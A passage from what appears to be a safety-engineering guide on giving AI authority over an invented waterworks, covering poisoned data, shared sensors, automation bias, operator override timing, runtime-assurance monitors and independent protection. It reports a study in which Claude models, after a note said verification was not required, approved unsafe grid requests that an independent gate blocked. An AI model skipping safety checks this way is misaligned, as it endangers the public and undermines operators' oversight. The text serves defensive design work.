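Poisoned data consists of false or misleading records that teach a model the wrong behaviour. An intruder could add them, but CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that poisoning can also be accidental. If the waterworks trained its pump AI on records from the biased analyser, the AI would learn to deliver 0.3 mg/L when it should deliver 0.8. Repairing the analyser would not correct the model, which engineers would have to retrain without the bad records.

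The connection that carries data out of the plant can also let an attacker in. If an AI outside the control network logs in whenever it needs data, anyone who takes over the AI or its vendor may be able to use that login. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore prefer that the plant push data out. A server inside the plant sends selected readings to a storage area outside, and the AI reads them there. For transfers to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and audited storage areas.

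This suits the advice variant well, because the suggestion can reach the operator on a separate screen. It doesn't make the readings more accurate, and an attacker could still steal or change them in the storage area.

The setpoint and pump variants need a way to send commands back, so one-way transfer can't isolate them completely. The owner can run the AI inside the control network or allow a single narrow return path. *Narrow and Deep* gives an example of the second arrangement. Its agent can change setpoints only through ordinary software, which checks the value, the size of the step, the total change over time and the time since the last change. It then writes the setpoint, reads it back and records the command.

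### Whether the protection shares a sensor

A safeguard that uses the same data as the AI can fail at the same time and for the same reason. If the device that closes the waterworks' outlet relies on the biased analyser, it gets a reading of 0.8 mg/L, well above its threshold of 0.5, and leaves the outlet open. With its own accurate sensor, it would get a reading of 0.3 and close the outlet.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this effect in a simulated power grid with 26 solar installations. An automated system requested permission to release more solar power, and a safety gate checked whether the voltage would stay within its limit. Xia compared several gates on 1,654 requests, all chosen to be close to the limit, under false data and under ordinary errors in the grid's records. The first gate in the table used the same data as the requesting system. The second also used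 four voltage readings from customers' meters and, where possible, a small trial change.

| Result | Shared data | With independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, with false solar data | 95% | 3.1% |
| Unsafe requests approved, with a solar unit recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Safe requests rejected, with correct data | 3% | 22% |

The gate on shared data already included a standard test for bad measurements, and without the false data it would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests. Requesting new readings from the compromised source barely helped, and the gate still approved 94% of unsafe requests. A 1% safety margin cut that to 22% but also rejected every safe request. Independent readings worked much better, but an improved version of the independent gate still approved 20% of unsafe requests when Xia designed false data to defeat it. The wrong-phase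 error was also harder to catch because the meters relied on the same faulty records.

Xia then let three Claude models make the decisions. Without a gate, they usually consulted the independent meters on their own, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. But after Xia added a note saying that verification wasn't required, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them. The independent gate blocked all three. A capable AI may check its own data well, but the owner shouldn't rely on it to do so every time.

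A single faulty altimeter contributed to the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam, which killed nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left altimeter showed a height of −8 feet. The automatic throttle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. Dekker (2023), in a human factors report on the accident, noted that the crew received no warning of the altimeter fault. Reliance on one sensor was also a problem in the later Boeing 737 MAX.

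A separate sensor helps only if its alarm reaches someone. Scotland's drinking water regulator, DWQR, found that during a 2025 incident at the Clatto waterworks, alarm signals from a chlorine monitor never reached the control centre because they were configured incorrectly. Scottish Water had no regular test that would have revealed the fault. A good answer includes a drawing of both signal paths, from sensor to action, and the date when staff last tested the alarm by triggering it.

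### Stricter demands as authority grows

An operator who receives advice can wait for a hand-tested sample. A closed loop keeps acting on the wrong value until something stops it, so it needs automatic checks. These are suggested minimum demands for the invented waterworks, not a published standard:

| Question | Advice | Setpoint | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Staff test a sample before entering an unusually low setpoint | Software compares two different analysers and stops the AI if they disagree | As for setpoint, and software compares the readings with the chlorine delivered |
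| Age | The screen shows when the sensor took each reading | The controller rejects a setpoint based on old readings | The AI loses control of the pump as soon as a reading is too old |
| Training data | The vendor tells operators which conditions are missing | The AI acts only in operating modes that the data covers | As for setpoint, and engineers simulate the failure of every sensor |
| Changes on the way | The plant pushes data out and the AI has no access back in | Commands return by one narrow, checked path | The AI and its sensors stay inside the control network |
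| Protection | The check on entered values doesn't depend on the AI's data | The outlet valve has its own sensor | Protection against overdosing and underdosing has its own sensors |

The columns assume that the operator in the advice variant has time to check and does so. Long underdosing could kill someone, so a second analyser is worth buying even for that variant, and would be worth considering if the plant had no AI.

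## Asking whether people can reject its advice or stop its actions

Good data won't prevent every mistake, so most plants also rely on an operator to catch the rest. In the advice variant of the waterworks, the operator has to recognise a bad suggestion before entering it, which depends mostly on judgement. In the setpoint and pump variants the AI acts first, so the operator has to notice the problem and stop it before the water leaves the tank. Whether they can do so depends mostly on how much time they have. An owner who writes "operator supervises" in the plans should be able to show that an operator on an ordinary shift can catch these mistakes in time.

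### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can cause what psychologists call commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite contradictory evidence, as when an operator enters a suggested 0.3 mg/L. It can also cause omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when an operator overlooks a falling chlorine reading.

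Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid sometimes wasn't. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

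| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, but its harm was concentrated in the few events where it failed, so an owner who looked only at the average would miss that harm. Only one person with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

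On average, these people thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They already expected it to make mistakes, so warning operators that an AI can be wrong is not enough. People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors, and managers can influence that belief.

The students had only two five-minute practice runs, and a gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds. A waterworks operator knows the process and usually has minutes to think, so the 65% is a poor estimate of how often that operator would enter a bad dose. The experiment is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how common it would be in a plant.

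### Whether trained operators do better

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes in simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all the pilots still shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

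A larger body of evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments with different degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it did worse and knew less about what the system was doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. An AI at the waterworks would do this if it suggested a setpoint instead of only drawing the chlorine trend.

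Most of the 18 experiments used students and simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Their awareness of the situation rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures or have the expected effect on their workload.

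Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The automation helped crews to test the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that didn't close. The automation itself kept working, so no crew had to cope with wrong advice or with suddenly losing the automation. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, which captured whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what those readings were. When the researchers asked the crews directly, their answers did fit the lumberjack effect.

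The objection about the valve is strong for anyone deciding whether to rely on operators to reject advice. A stuck valve at the waterworks, with the AI still giving sensible suggestions, is a different problem from an AI that suggests 0.3 mg/L. But Jamieson and Skraaning have a good case against applying results from students directly to trained crews. In a separate reply to another researcher, they go further and doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. If they are right, an owner has to measure the catch rate in the plant rather than look it up in the literature. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces is still an open question.

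### What recent studies of AI advice add

Newer experiments in simulated control rooms mostly show that good advice helps. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) gave 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, control of a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87. One group had an AI that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to take. Another had the same screens and procedures without the AI. In two simpler scenarios, the group with the AI reacted and recovered faster. In the third, where the reactor was at risk of overheating and alarms flooded the screen, the only significant difference was that the group with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

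Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, ran a related experiment with 47 people. Those with AI support reported a lower workload and were more aware of the situation. Both studies measured the benefit of a working aid, so they don't show how often people would catch a faulty one. The result with the alarm flood is a reason for caution about giving operators an AI mainly to help them in emergencies.

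*What Is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is more informative about wrong advice. Its participants made an identification and then saw a recommendation that contradicted it. Members of the US public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. Both figures are far below Skitka's 65%. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but one plausible reason is that these participants had already committed to an answer. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but no more willing to accept good advice. The experiment left out omission errors, so it doesn't show whether a cadet would notice something the AI had missed.

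The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many operator screens also make corrections take more work, with one button to accept a suggestion and several steps to enter something else.

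### How many wrong suggestions get through

At one suggestion an hour, the waterworks AI makes 24 × 365 = 8,760 suggestions a year. Suppose 2% are wrong, which is about 175. The number that reach the plant depends on how many the operators catch:

wrong doses entered = suggestions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

About 18 wrong doses a year reach the plant if operators catch 90% of them, and about 105 if they catch 40%. Nobody has measured either rate at a real waterworks, but the 40% rate is close to the 35% of wrong instructions that the students in Skitka's study resisted.

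A more accurate AI can let more errors through if it also makes operators less careful. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1%, and operators who now rarely see a mistake go from catching 90% to catching 40%. The AI makes about 88 errors a year instead of 175, but about 53 reach the plant instead of 18. Under these assumptions, the new model's error rate would have to be a sixth of the old one to let through no more errors than before.

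Most wrong suggestions would do little harm, since anything from 0.5 to 4 mg/L is acceptable at normal flow. If one wrong suggestion in ten is outside those limits, the AI makes about 18 dangerous suggestions a year. Between 2 and 11 of them would reach the water, depending on the operators. That is too many for a hazard that could kill someone. The range check on entered values should stop these at normal flow unless someone uses the exception procedure. Operators can then concentrate on mistakes that a fixed range can't catch, such as a dose too low for an unusually high flow.

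Operators will also reject some good suggestions. This does little harm at this plant, because leaving the setpoint at 1.0 mg/L is safe under normal conditions. Managers of a plant where doing nothing is dangerous would have to count those mistakes as well, and might reasonably want their operators to be less sceptical.

### Making bad advice easier to reject

Skitka's next experiment gives little support for using a second person as a check. She had 144 students do the flying task alone or in pairs, some with the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither a partner nor the prompt reduced errors, though the partner also had arithmetic to do, much as a second operator in a control room has other duties. Telling students that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference either. Teaching them about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed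 from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors.

The second person in an exception procedure should therefore work out the dose separately instead of just countersigning the first person's figure. For the same reason, the plant should keep its ordinary low-chlorine alarm even if the AI also gives warnings. Operators who expect the AI to warn them will probably watch the chlorine reading less closely.

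*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several other measures. Staff can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and the software can show a range instead of a single number. Managers can ask staff for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the recommendation, keep the workload low enough for staff to think, and audit a sample of the cases where staff agreed.

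At the waterworks, an operator could enter an intended setpoint before seeing the AI's suggestion. If the two differ by more than 0.2 mg/L, the operator would test a water sample before choosing. Entering a setpoint 24 times a day would soon become a formality, so the software could ask for one only when the AI suggests changing the current setpoint by more than 0.1 mg/L. Written reasons can become a formality too, since logging "Agreed with AI" every hour doesn't show that the operator thought about the suggestion.

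Another approach is to offer alternatives. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools to support decisions in a working power-grid control room. It gives operators several plans to choose from for relieving an overloaded part of the grid. Having to compare plans may keep them more involved than pressing a button marked "accept". However, having several plans won't help if they all rest on the same wrong reading. The approach also suits a power grid better than chlorine dosing, where the alternatives would just be similar numbers.

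### Whether there is time to stop a closed loop

Once a closed loop has acted, the operator can only limit the damage. Engineers can check whether this is realistic by adding up the time it takes to detect the error, notice the alarm, diagnose the cause and act, then comparing the total with the time to harm. These are the invented figures for the pump variant when the AI suddenly doses 0.3 mg/L:

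| Step | Minutes | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting: the reading falls and sets off an alarm | 5 | A delay that engineers added to avoid false alarms |
| Noticing: the operator sees the alarm | 5 | Other alarms, or work elsewhere on the site |
| Diagnosing: the operator works out what is wrong | 10 | Conflicting readings, or an AI that reports no fault |
| Acting: the operator closes the tank's outlet and stops the inflow | 2 | A valve that someone has to turn by hand |
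| Total | 22 | |

The operator needs 22 minutes to respond. The first bad water leaves the tank after 30 minutes at the normal flow, which gives the operator eight minutes to spare, but after only 15 minutes at double the flow, which is seven minutes too soon. The tank holds 500 cubic metres, so the time available in minutes is 30,000 divided by the flow in cubic metres an hour. Above about 1,360 cubic metres an hour, the operator has less than 22 minutes and no longer counts as a safeguard against this error.

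The action has to deal with water already in the tank. If an operator only switches the AI off and restores the dose to 1.0 mg/L, incoming water is dosed correctly, but by then 22 minutes' worth of underdosed water, about 367 cubic metres, is on its way to the outlet. Closing the outlet keeps that water in the tank. Water at 0.3 mg/L needs 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 minutes of contact, so in this simplified tank staff could hold it a little longer, test it and release it. If the AI had stopped dosing completely, waiting wouldn't help, and staff would have to add chlorine or discard the water.

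At night, the second step can take most of the time. If an on-call worker needs an extra 40 minutes to reach the site, the total is 62 minutes, and more than 500 cubic metres of bad water has left by then. A valve the worker can close from home would remove the travel delay, but it would add another remote connection to the authority record.

The setpoint variant is less demanding because the range check limits the effect of most errors. The main exception is an inlet sensor that reads too high, in which case the response time is counted from the second analyser's alarm.

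#### What engineers usually assume

In alarm management, an alarm should mean that the operator has something specific to do and enough time to do it. A message that needs no response belongs in a log. In layer of protection analysis, a common way of counting a plant's safeguards, process safety engineers typically assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten, even with a clear alarm, a written procedure, training and enough time.

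There is no universal figure for sufficient time. Companies often choose a minimum between 10 and 30 minutes, depending on how complicated the response is, and some nuclear safety analyses do not count on any operator action in the first half hour. These figures are conventions rather than measurements of any particular control room. At normal flow, the waterworks operator has 25 minutes after the alarm sounds and needs 17, which would satisfy a ten-minute rule but not a 30-minute one. At double flow, only ten minutes remain, which meets the ten-minute rule even though the operator still needs 17. A plant's own estimate should therefore take precedence whenever it is longer than the rule of thumb.

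The convention of one failure in ten applies to an operator who hears an alarm and knows that something is wrong. It is equivalent to a catch rate of 90%, the better of the two rates in the advice example. But a plausible suggestion on a screen sets off no alarm, so an owner shouldn't apply the convention's 90% to the advice variant.

Even in the pump variant, an operator who fails to stop one in ten dangerous errors isn't much protection. If the AI made one such error a year, bad water would reach the town about once a decade. The devices against overdosing and underdosing are still necessary, and the operator is an additional safeguard.

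#### Measuring the steps and buying more time

Owners can measure these times, as Amazu and colleagues did from the simulator's logs. In their simplest scenario, reaction time ran from the start of the fault until the participant switched a valve to manual, response time until the valve was at the right setting, and recovery time until the alarm cleared. They note that real plants also record such manual actions but rarely analyse them.

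The slow responses matter more than the average. If diagnosis takes 20 minutes instead of ten in one drill out of four, those drills take 32 minutes in total, and the water has left by then. Diagnosis can also fail altogether, as it did for the worker at Glassford.

Fewer alarms may help people notice and diagnose problems. In the alarm-flood scenario, Amazu and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when the system filtered out non-critical alarms, though they took longer to respond.

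If the plant also set an alarm at 0.7 mg/L, the cap of 0.1 mg/L an hour suggested for the authority record would give the operator about two and a half hours instead of 25 minutes. A faulty AI that kept lowering the dose would take two hours to get from 0.7 to 0.5, the lowest safe concentration at normal flow, and the water would then spend half an hour in the tank. The cap has to be outside the AI's control. It would also slow the response to a real change in the water, so engineers have to check that the plant can tolerate the delay.

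### What a working override needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Their conditions for successful intervention include authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the situation. Legal duties under the EU's AI Act overlap with some of these conditions, but an owner can formally comply and still have an override that nobody would use.

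To meet the authority condition, the operator on shift must be able to stop the AI and close the outlet without first calling a manager, since a ten-minute phone call would use up the eight spare minutes. The plant should also name one person per shift to make the decision. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI for hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An operator and an on-call engineer could easily do the same.

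Engineers should test the switch under realistic conditions. It should work even when the AI's computer has frozen, and the AI's account should have no way to block or reverse it. Engineers also have to find out what the pump does once the AI is off. If the pump holds the last command, switching off an AI that has just chosen 0.3 mg/L leaves the dose at 0.3 mg/L. The AI should stay off until someone deliberately restarts it, which would avoid the kind of surprise that followed the restored connection at the Goonyella mine.

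To make the decision, the operator needs to know the flow, the time left before the water reaches the outlet, what the AI is currently commanding, and the chlorine concentration from a sensor that the AI doesn't control. Explaining the AI's behaviour in more detail may help less than designers hope. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that showing operators what automation was doing improved performance when it controlled individual components. A further experiment, with automation that carried out whole procedures, did not reproduce the benefit. A dosing AI is closer to the first kind of automation, while an LLM agent that works through a start-up sequence is closer to the second.

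Operator drills should include cases where the AI is wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. If the AI is right in every drill, operators learn to agree with it. Drills also help them keep the ability to run the plant by hand, which they may lose if the AI runs it every day.

Penalties are harder to see because few managers would admit to them. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. In a waterworks, the pressure might come from a monthly chart of chlorine costs, or from a supervisor who always asks operators why they overrode the AI but never why they agreed with it. Closing the outlet interrupts the supply and will sometimes prove unnecessary. An operator who got into trouble for the last false alarm will wait longer next time. The owner should decide in advance that a reasonable stop is acceptable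 even if the AI was right, and should check how managers treated the people who made one.

### How to tell whether oversight is real

Oversight is nominal when someone has the job of checking the AI but rarely changes the outcome. Several measures can reveal nominal oversight, but each has limits.

| Measure | Warning sign | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Operators accept everything, including suggestions that later prove wrong | A good AI deserves a high rate |
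| Review time | Operators accept within a second or two | An open screen isn't proof of attention, and a skilled operator may already know the readings |
| Correct first judgements that wrong advice overturned | Operators often abandon a sound setpoint | The operator must record a judgement before seeing the advice |
| Planted errors caught | Operators enter plausible but wrong values | The test may be too easy, or operators may expect it |
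| Time taken in unannounced drills | The slower drills exceed the time to harm | Staff can run only a few, and may treat a drill differently from a real fault |

Acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. Suppose 2% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, or about 15 a month, and operators accept every correct one. If they catch 90% of the errors, they accept 98.2% of all suggestions and let through 18 wrong doses a year. If they catch only 40%, they accept 99.2% and let through 105. A few rejected good suggestions could hide this one-point difference completely. A rate of exactly 100% over several months is still a useful warning, because it would mean operators had accepted every mistake.

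It is more useful to find out who was right when people and the AI disagreed. The *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned system for a particle detector at CERN in which operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the software would compare their commands with the AI's recommendations. A waterworks could do the same, mostly with data it already has. Because the operators' own judgement is in question, someone else should check a sample of their marks against laboratory results.

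*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, discusses a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases where a person was right at first and then changed the answer because of wrong advice. This separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. An operator who would have chosen a bad setpoint anyway needs different training from one who gave up a good setpoint on the AI's advice.

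Planted errors come closest to measuring whether operators would reject bad advice. Staff can put them in a simulator, or on the live screen if separate software prevents the planted value from reaching the controller. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when. The errors have to be plausible, because almost anyone would reject 0.03 mg/L. A better test is 0.6 mg/L at a flow of 1,600 cubic metres an hour, which looks only slightly low but gives a product of 0.6 × 18.75 = 11.25.

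Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If operators catch 18 out of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. With 175 wrong suggestions a year, about 5 to 53 would reach the plant. Adding a few tests each month would narrow the range over time and show whether operators become less careful as they get used to the AI.

If the catch rate is low, the owner can try better training or a better screen and measure again. Until the results improve, the owner should assume that whatever the AI suggests will reach the plant. Without a range check on entered values, the advice variant then has the same practical authority as an AI that writes setpoints with no limits, so it needs the oversight duties in that row of the table.

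## Asking what happens when the AI fails

If operators may miss some of an AI's mistakes, the plant itself has to contain them. Some failures set off an alarm within seconds, while others can look like good performance for months. The owner should therefore work out in advance how each kind would become apparent and what would then keep the water safe.

### How an AI can fail

| Failure | Example in the waterworks | How it shows itself |
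|---|---|---|
| No output | The AI's computer crashes | New setpoints stop arriving, which a simple timer can detect |
| Frozen output | The model stalls, but its communication software keeps sending 0.8 mg/L | Messages arrive on time, but the value stays the same when the flow changes |
| Plausible wrong output | The AI chooses 0.8 mg/L when a high flow requires 1.0 | Only a comparison with the flow, or an independent check, reveals the error |
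| Slow drift towards a limit | The AI lowers the setpoint by 0.02 mg/L a day | Each change looks normal, but after ten days the setpoint has gone from 1.0 to 0.8 |
| Corrupted objective | Someone changes the AI's settings so that it saves chlorine and ignores disinfection | The chlorine bill falls, and the setpoint stays at the lowest permitted value |

A crash is the easiest failure to handle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks whether the AI has delivered a fresh output in time. A frozen model can pass that check if other software keeps resending its last answer with a new timestamp. To catch this, engineers can make the AI send each setpoint with the flow reading it was based on. The controller then compares that reading with the current flow.

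A corrupted objective is harder to detect because nothing has stopped working. Koelemij warns that the AI keeps working towards a goal that conflicts with safe operation. An intruder could cause this, but so could a manager who asks for lower chlorine costs. Tests of the model's accuracy may not help, since it can predict the chlorine concentration perfectly and still aim for the wrong one. An AI that stays at its lowest permitted setpoint for weeks is worth investigating, although one that is saving chlorine safely would also stay there. Engineers should treat a change to the AI's objective as seriously as a change to the control program.

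### Limits outside the AI

The first defence is conventional software between the AI and the equipment. It checks each command's value, how fast the value is changing, and whether the AI may act in the plant's current operating mode.

A limit on the value is valid only under certain conditions. The waterworks' lowest permitted setpoint, or floor, of 0.8 mg/L gives a product of 24 at normal flow but only 12 at double the flow, where the floor would have to be 1.0. Stopping the AI above 1,600 cubic metres an hour, as suggested earlier, is one answer. Another is a floor that rises with the flow. The contact time in minutes is 30,000 divided by the flow, so:

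lowest safe concentration (mg/L) = 15 ÷ (30,000 ÷ flow) = flow ÷ 2,000

This assumes the analyser is right. With the two analysers described earlier, the water could contain up to 0.3 mg/L less than the first one shows without setting off an alarm. A careful engineer would raise the floor by that amount.

| Flow (m³ an hour) | Contact time (minutes) | Lowest safe concentration (mg/L) | Floor with allowance for analyser error (mg/L) |
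|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,600 | 18.75 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The original floor therefore has enough allowance at normal flow but none at 1,600 cubic metres an hour.

Raising the floor at the moment the flow increases is also too late for some of the water. Suppose the flow doubles while the tank is full of water at 0.8 mg/L. Water that has just entered gets 15 minutes of contact instead of 30. Water that entered 7.5 minutes earlier gets 18.75 minutes in total, which is just enough. The water that entered during those 7.5 minutes, about 125 cubic metres, leaves with too little disinfection. The control software should therefore raise the dose first and hold back the increase in flow for at least 7.5 minutes.

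Only the floor can stop the chlorine dose from drifting down slowly, because a limit on how fast the dose can change still allows gradual decreases. That limit should usually be stricter for decreases than for increases, because the plant may suddenly need more chlorine.

The safe range can also change with the operating mode. If staff drain half the tank for repairs, water at normal flow gets only 15 minutes of contact, and a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L again gives 12 mg·min/L. The software should work out the mode from the tank's level and the valve positions, without relying on the AI to report it.

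Engineers also have to decide what the software does after it rejects a command. Keeping the last accepted setpoint is fine for one bad value in steady conditions. If the AI keeps sending bad values while the flow rises, the old setpoint may become unsafe, so after a few rejections the software should switch to a setpoint calculated from the flow.

#### Checking the effect of a command

In some processes, such as operating a power grid, no fixed range is safe because the effect of a command depends on everything else that is happening. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests software that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would overload a line, the software replaces it with a safer one. The table shows average results from 30 simulated runs of up to 200 steps, without forced outages. A line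 loading of 1.00 is the limit.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 164.3 | 0.92 |
| AI with the check | 187.6 | 0.89 |
| Random actions with the check | 102.1 | 0.96 |

The check helped, but it couldn't make up for a bad controller. Random actions with the check did worse than the AI without it, probably because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a state with no good options. These figures don't support Malik's description of the check as a guarantee that holds however poor the AI is.

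In tests with a forced line outage, the AI alone failed within 50 steps on average. Adding the check to the same AI helped, but the check had to intervene often. Malik suggests treating frequent interventions as a sign that the AI is poorly suited to its task. A waterworks could likewise count rejected setpoints each week and investigate a rise, even though the limits stopped them all.

### Runtime assurance: a simple controller in reserve

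Runtime assurance goes further than rejecting single commands. A monitor watches the process while the AI runs it, and takes control away from the AI before the process reaches a state from which the plant can't recover. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- an advanced controller, such as an AI, that performs well but that nobody has proved safe
- a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified
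- a monitor that decides which of them is in control

The simple controller doesn't have to perform as well as the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. At the waterworks, it could be the conventional chlorine controller, which might use more chlorine than the AI.

#### The switching rule

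Engineers work out the recoverable region, which is the set of all states from which the simple controller can bring the process back safely. Before the AI's next action is carried out, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is inside the region, the AI stays in control. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

For the pump variant, suppose engineers limit the pump so that the chlorine concentration can fall by at most 0.1 mg/L a minute. The conventional controller needs two minutes to take over and stop the fall, so the concentration could drop by another 0.2 after the switch. The lowest safe value at normal flow is 0.5, so the monitor has to switch at 0.7:

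switching point = lowest safe value + (fastest fall × time to recover)

If recovery really takes four minutes, the concentration falls to 0.3 and the monitor has failed. Switching at 0.9 would prevent this but leave the AI very little room below the usual 1.0.

The rule for handing control back to the AI should be stricter than the rule for taking it away, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Nesti and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. They calculated an index that was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region they were confident the simple controller could recover from. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1, but the neural network regained control only when it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole and the network began to lose control of it, the monitor switched to the simple controller,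 which restored the balance.

#### A test on a real robot

The accuracy of the monitor's prediction depends on its model of the process. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured this effect on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In most tests, a conventional controller with deliberate faults stood in for the AI. The monitor predicted 1 to 15 steps ahead, at 0.05 seconds per step. The table gives the largest deviation from the path. For the realistic simulation and the real robot, the figures come from the circular tracks.

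| Steps ahead | Idealised simulation | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was enough in 4,000 idealised runs, where the robot behaved exactly as the monitor's model predicted. In a realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the monitor had to look ten steps ahead. On the real robot, even ten steps were sometimes too few, and only 15 kept it within 1 metre in every test. The safety proof was correct for the model, but the model left out things that mattered in practice.

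Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead because they had little computing time to spare, and they never saw the omission cause a problem. This may be because their estimate of the recoverable region was very cautious. They still recommend that designers account for the risk.

Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot on an urban test track, with the monitor looking 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres and the backup took over about once per run, for about a second at most. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the arrangement would fail. The experiment is better evidence that engineers should set the safety margin by testing the real equipment. At the waterworks, they could switch from the AI to the conventional controller under many flows and time the recovery.

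#### Other reasons to switch

A monitor can also switch to a fallback when the AI's uncertainty passes a threshold. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, a 2026 paper on local power grids, describes an AI that hands over to a conventional optimiser in this way. Engineers set the threshold so that the fallback covers a chosen fraction of a collection of critical situations. This could catch unfamiliar conditions before any reading looks wrong. However, the chosen fraction applies only to situations like those in the collection, and an AI can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, so uncertainty should not be the only reason to switch.

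The design measures in ISO/IEC TR 5469 include switching mechanisms, supervision within safe limits, redundancy and diversity. A second AI trained on the same records would provide only weak redundancy, because it would probably make the same mistakes in conditions missing from those records.

Runtime assurance can't correct underdosed water that is already in the tank, so some errors need a defence that acts on the water itself.

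### Independent protection

The device that closes the waterworks' outlet responds to low chlorine, so it works the same way whether the AI has crashed, drifted or followed a corrupted objective.

Koelemij argues that such protection must also be deterministic, meaning that the same conditions always produce the same response. A small controller with a fixed threshold would be enough for the outlet valve, and engineers could change the threshold only at the device, with a key. The AI could receive a signal that the valve has closed, but it would have no connection that let it open the valve or change the threshold.

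#### How often protection has to work

Protective devices can fail too. A valve that stands open for years may stick, and nobody will know until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Suppose the device that closes the outlet develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months, so the device is out of action for 0.5 ÷ 50 = 1% of the time. It therefore fails about once in every 100 times the plant needs it. Testing every two years would double the failure rate to 2%.

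The frequency of harm depends on both numbers:

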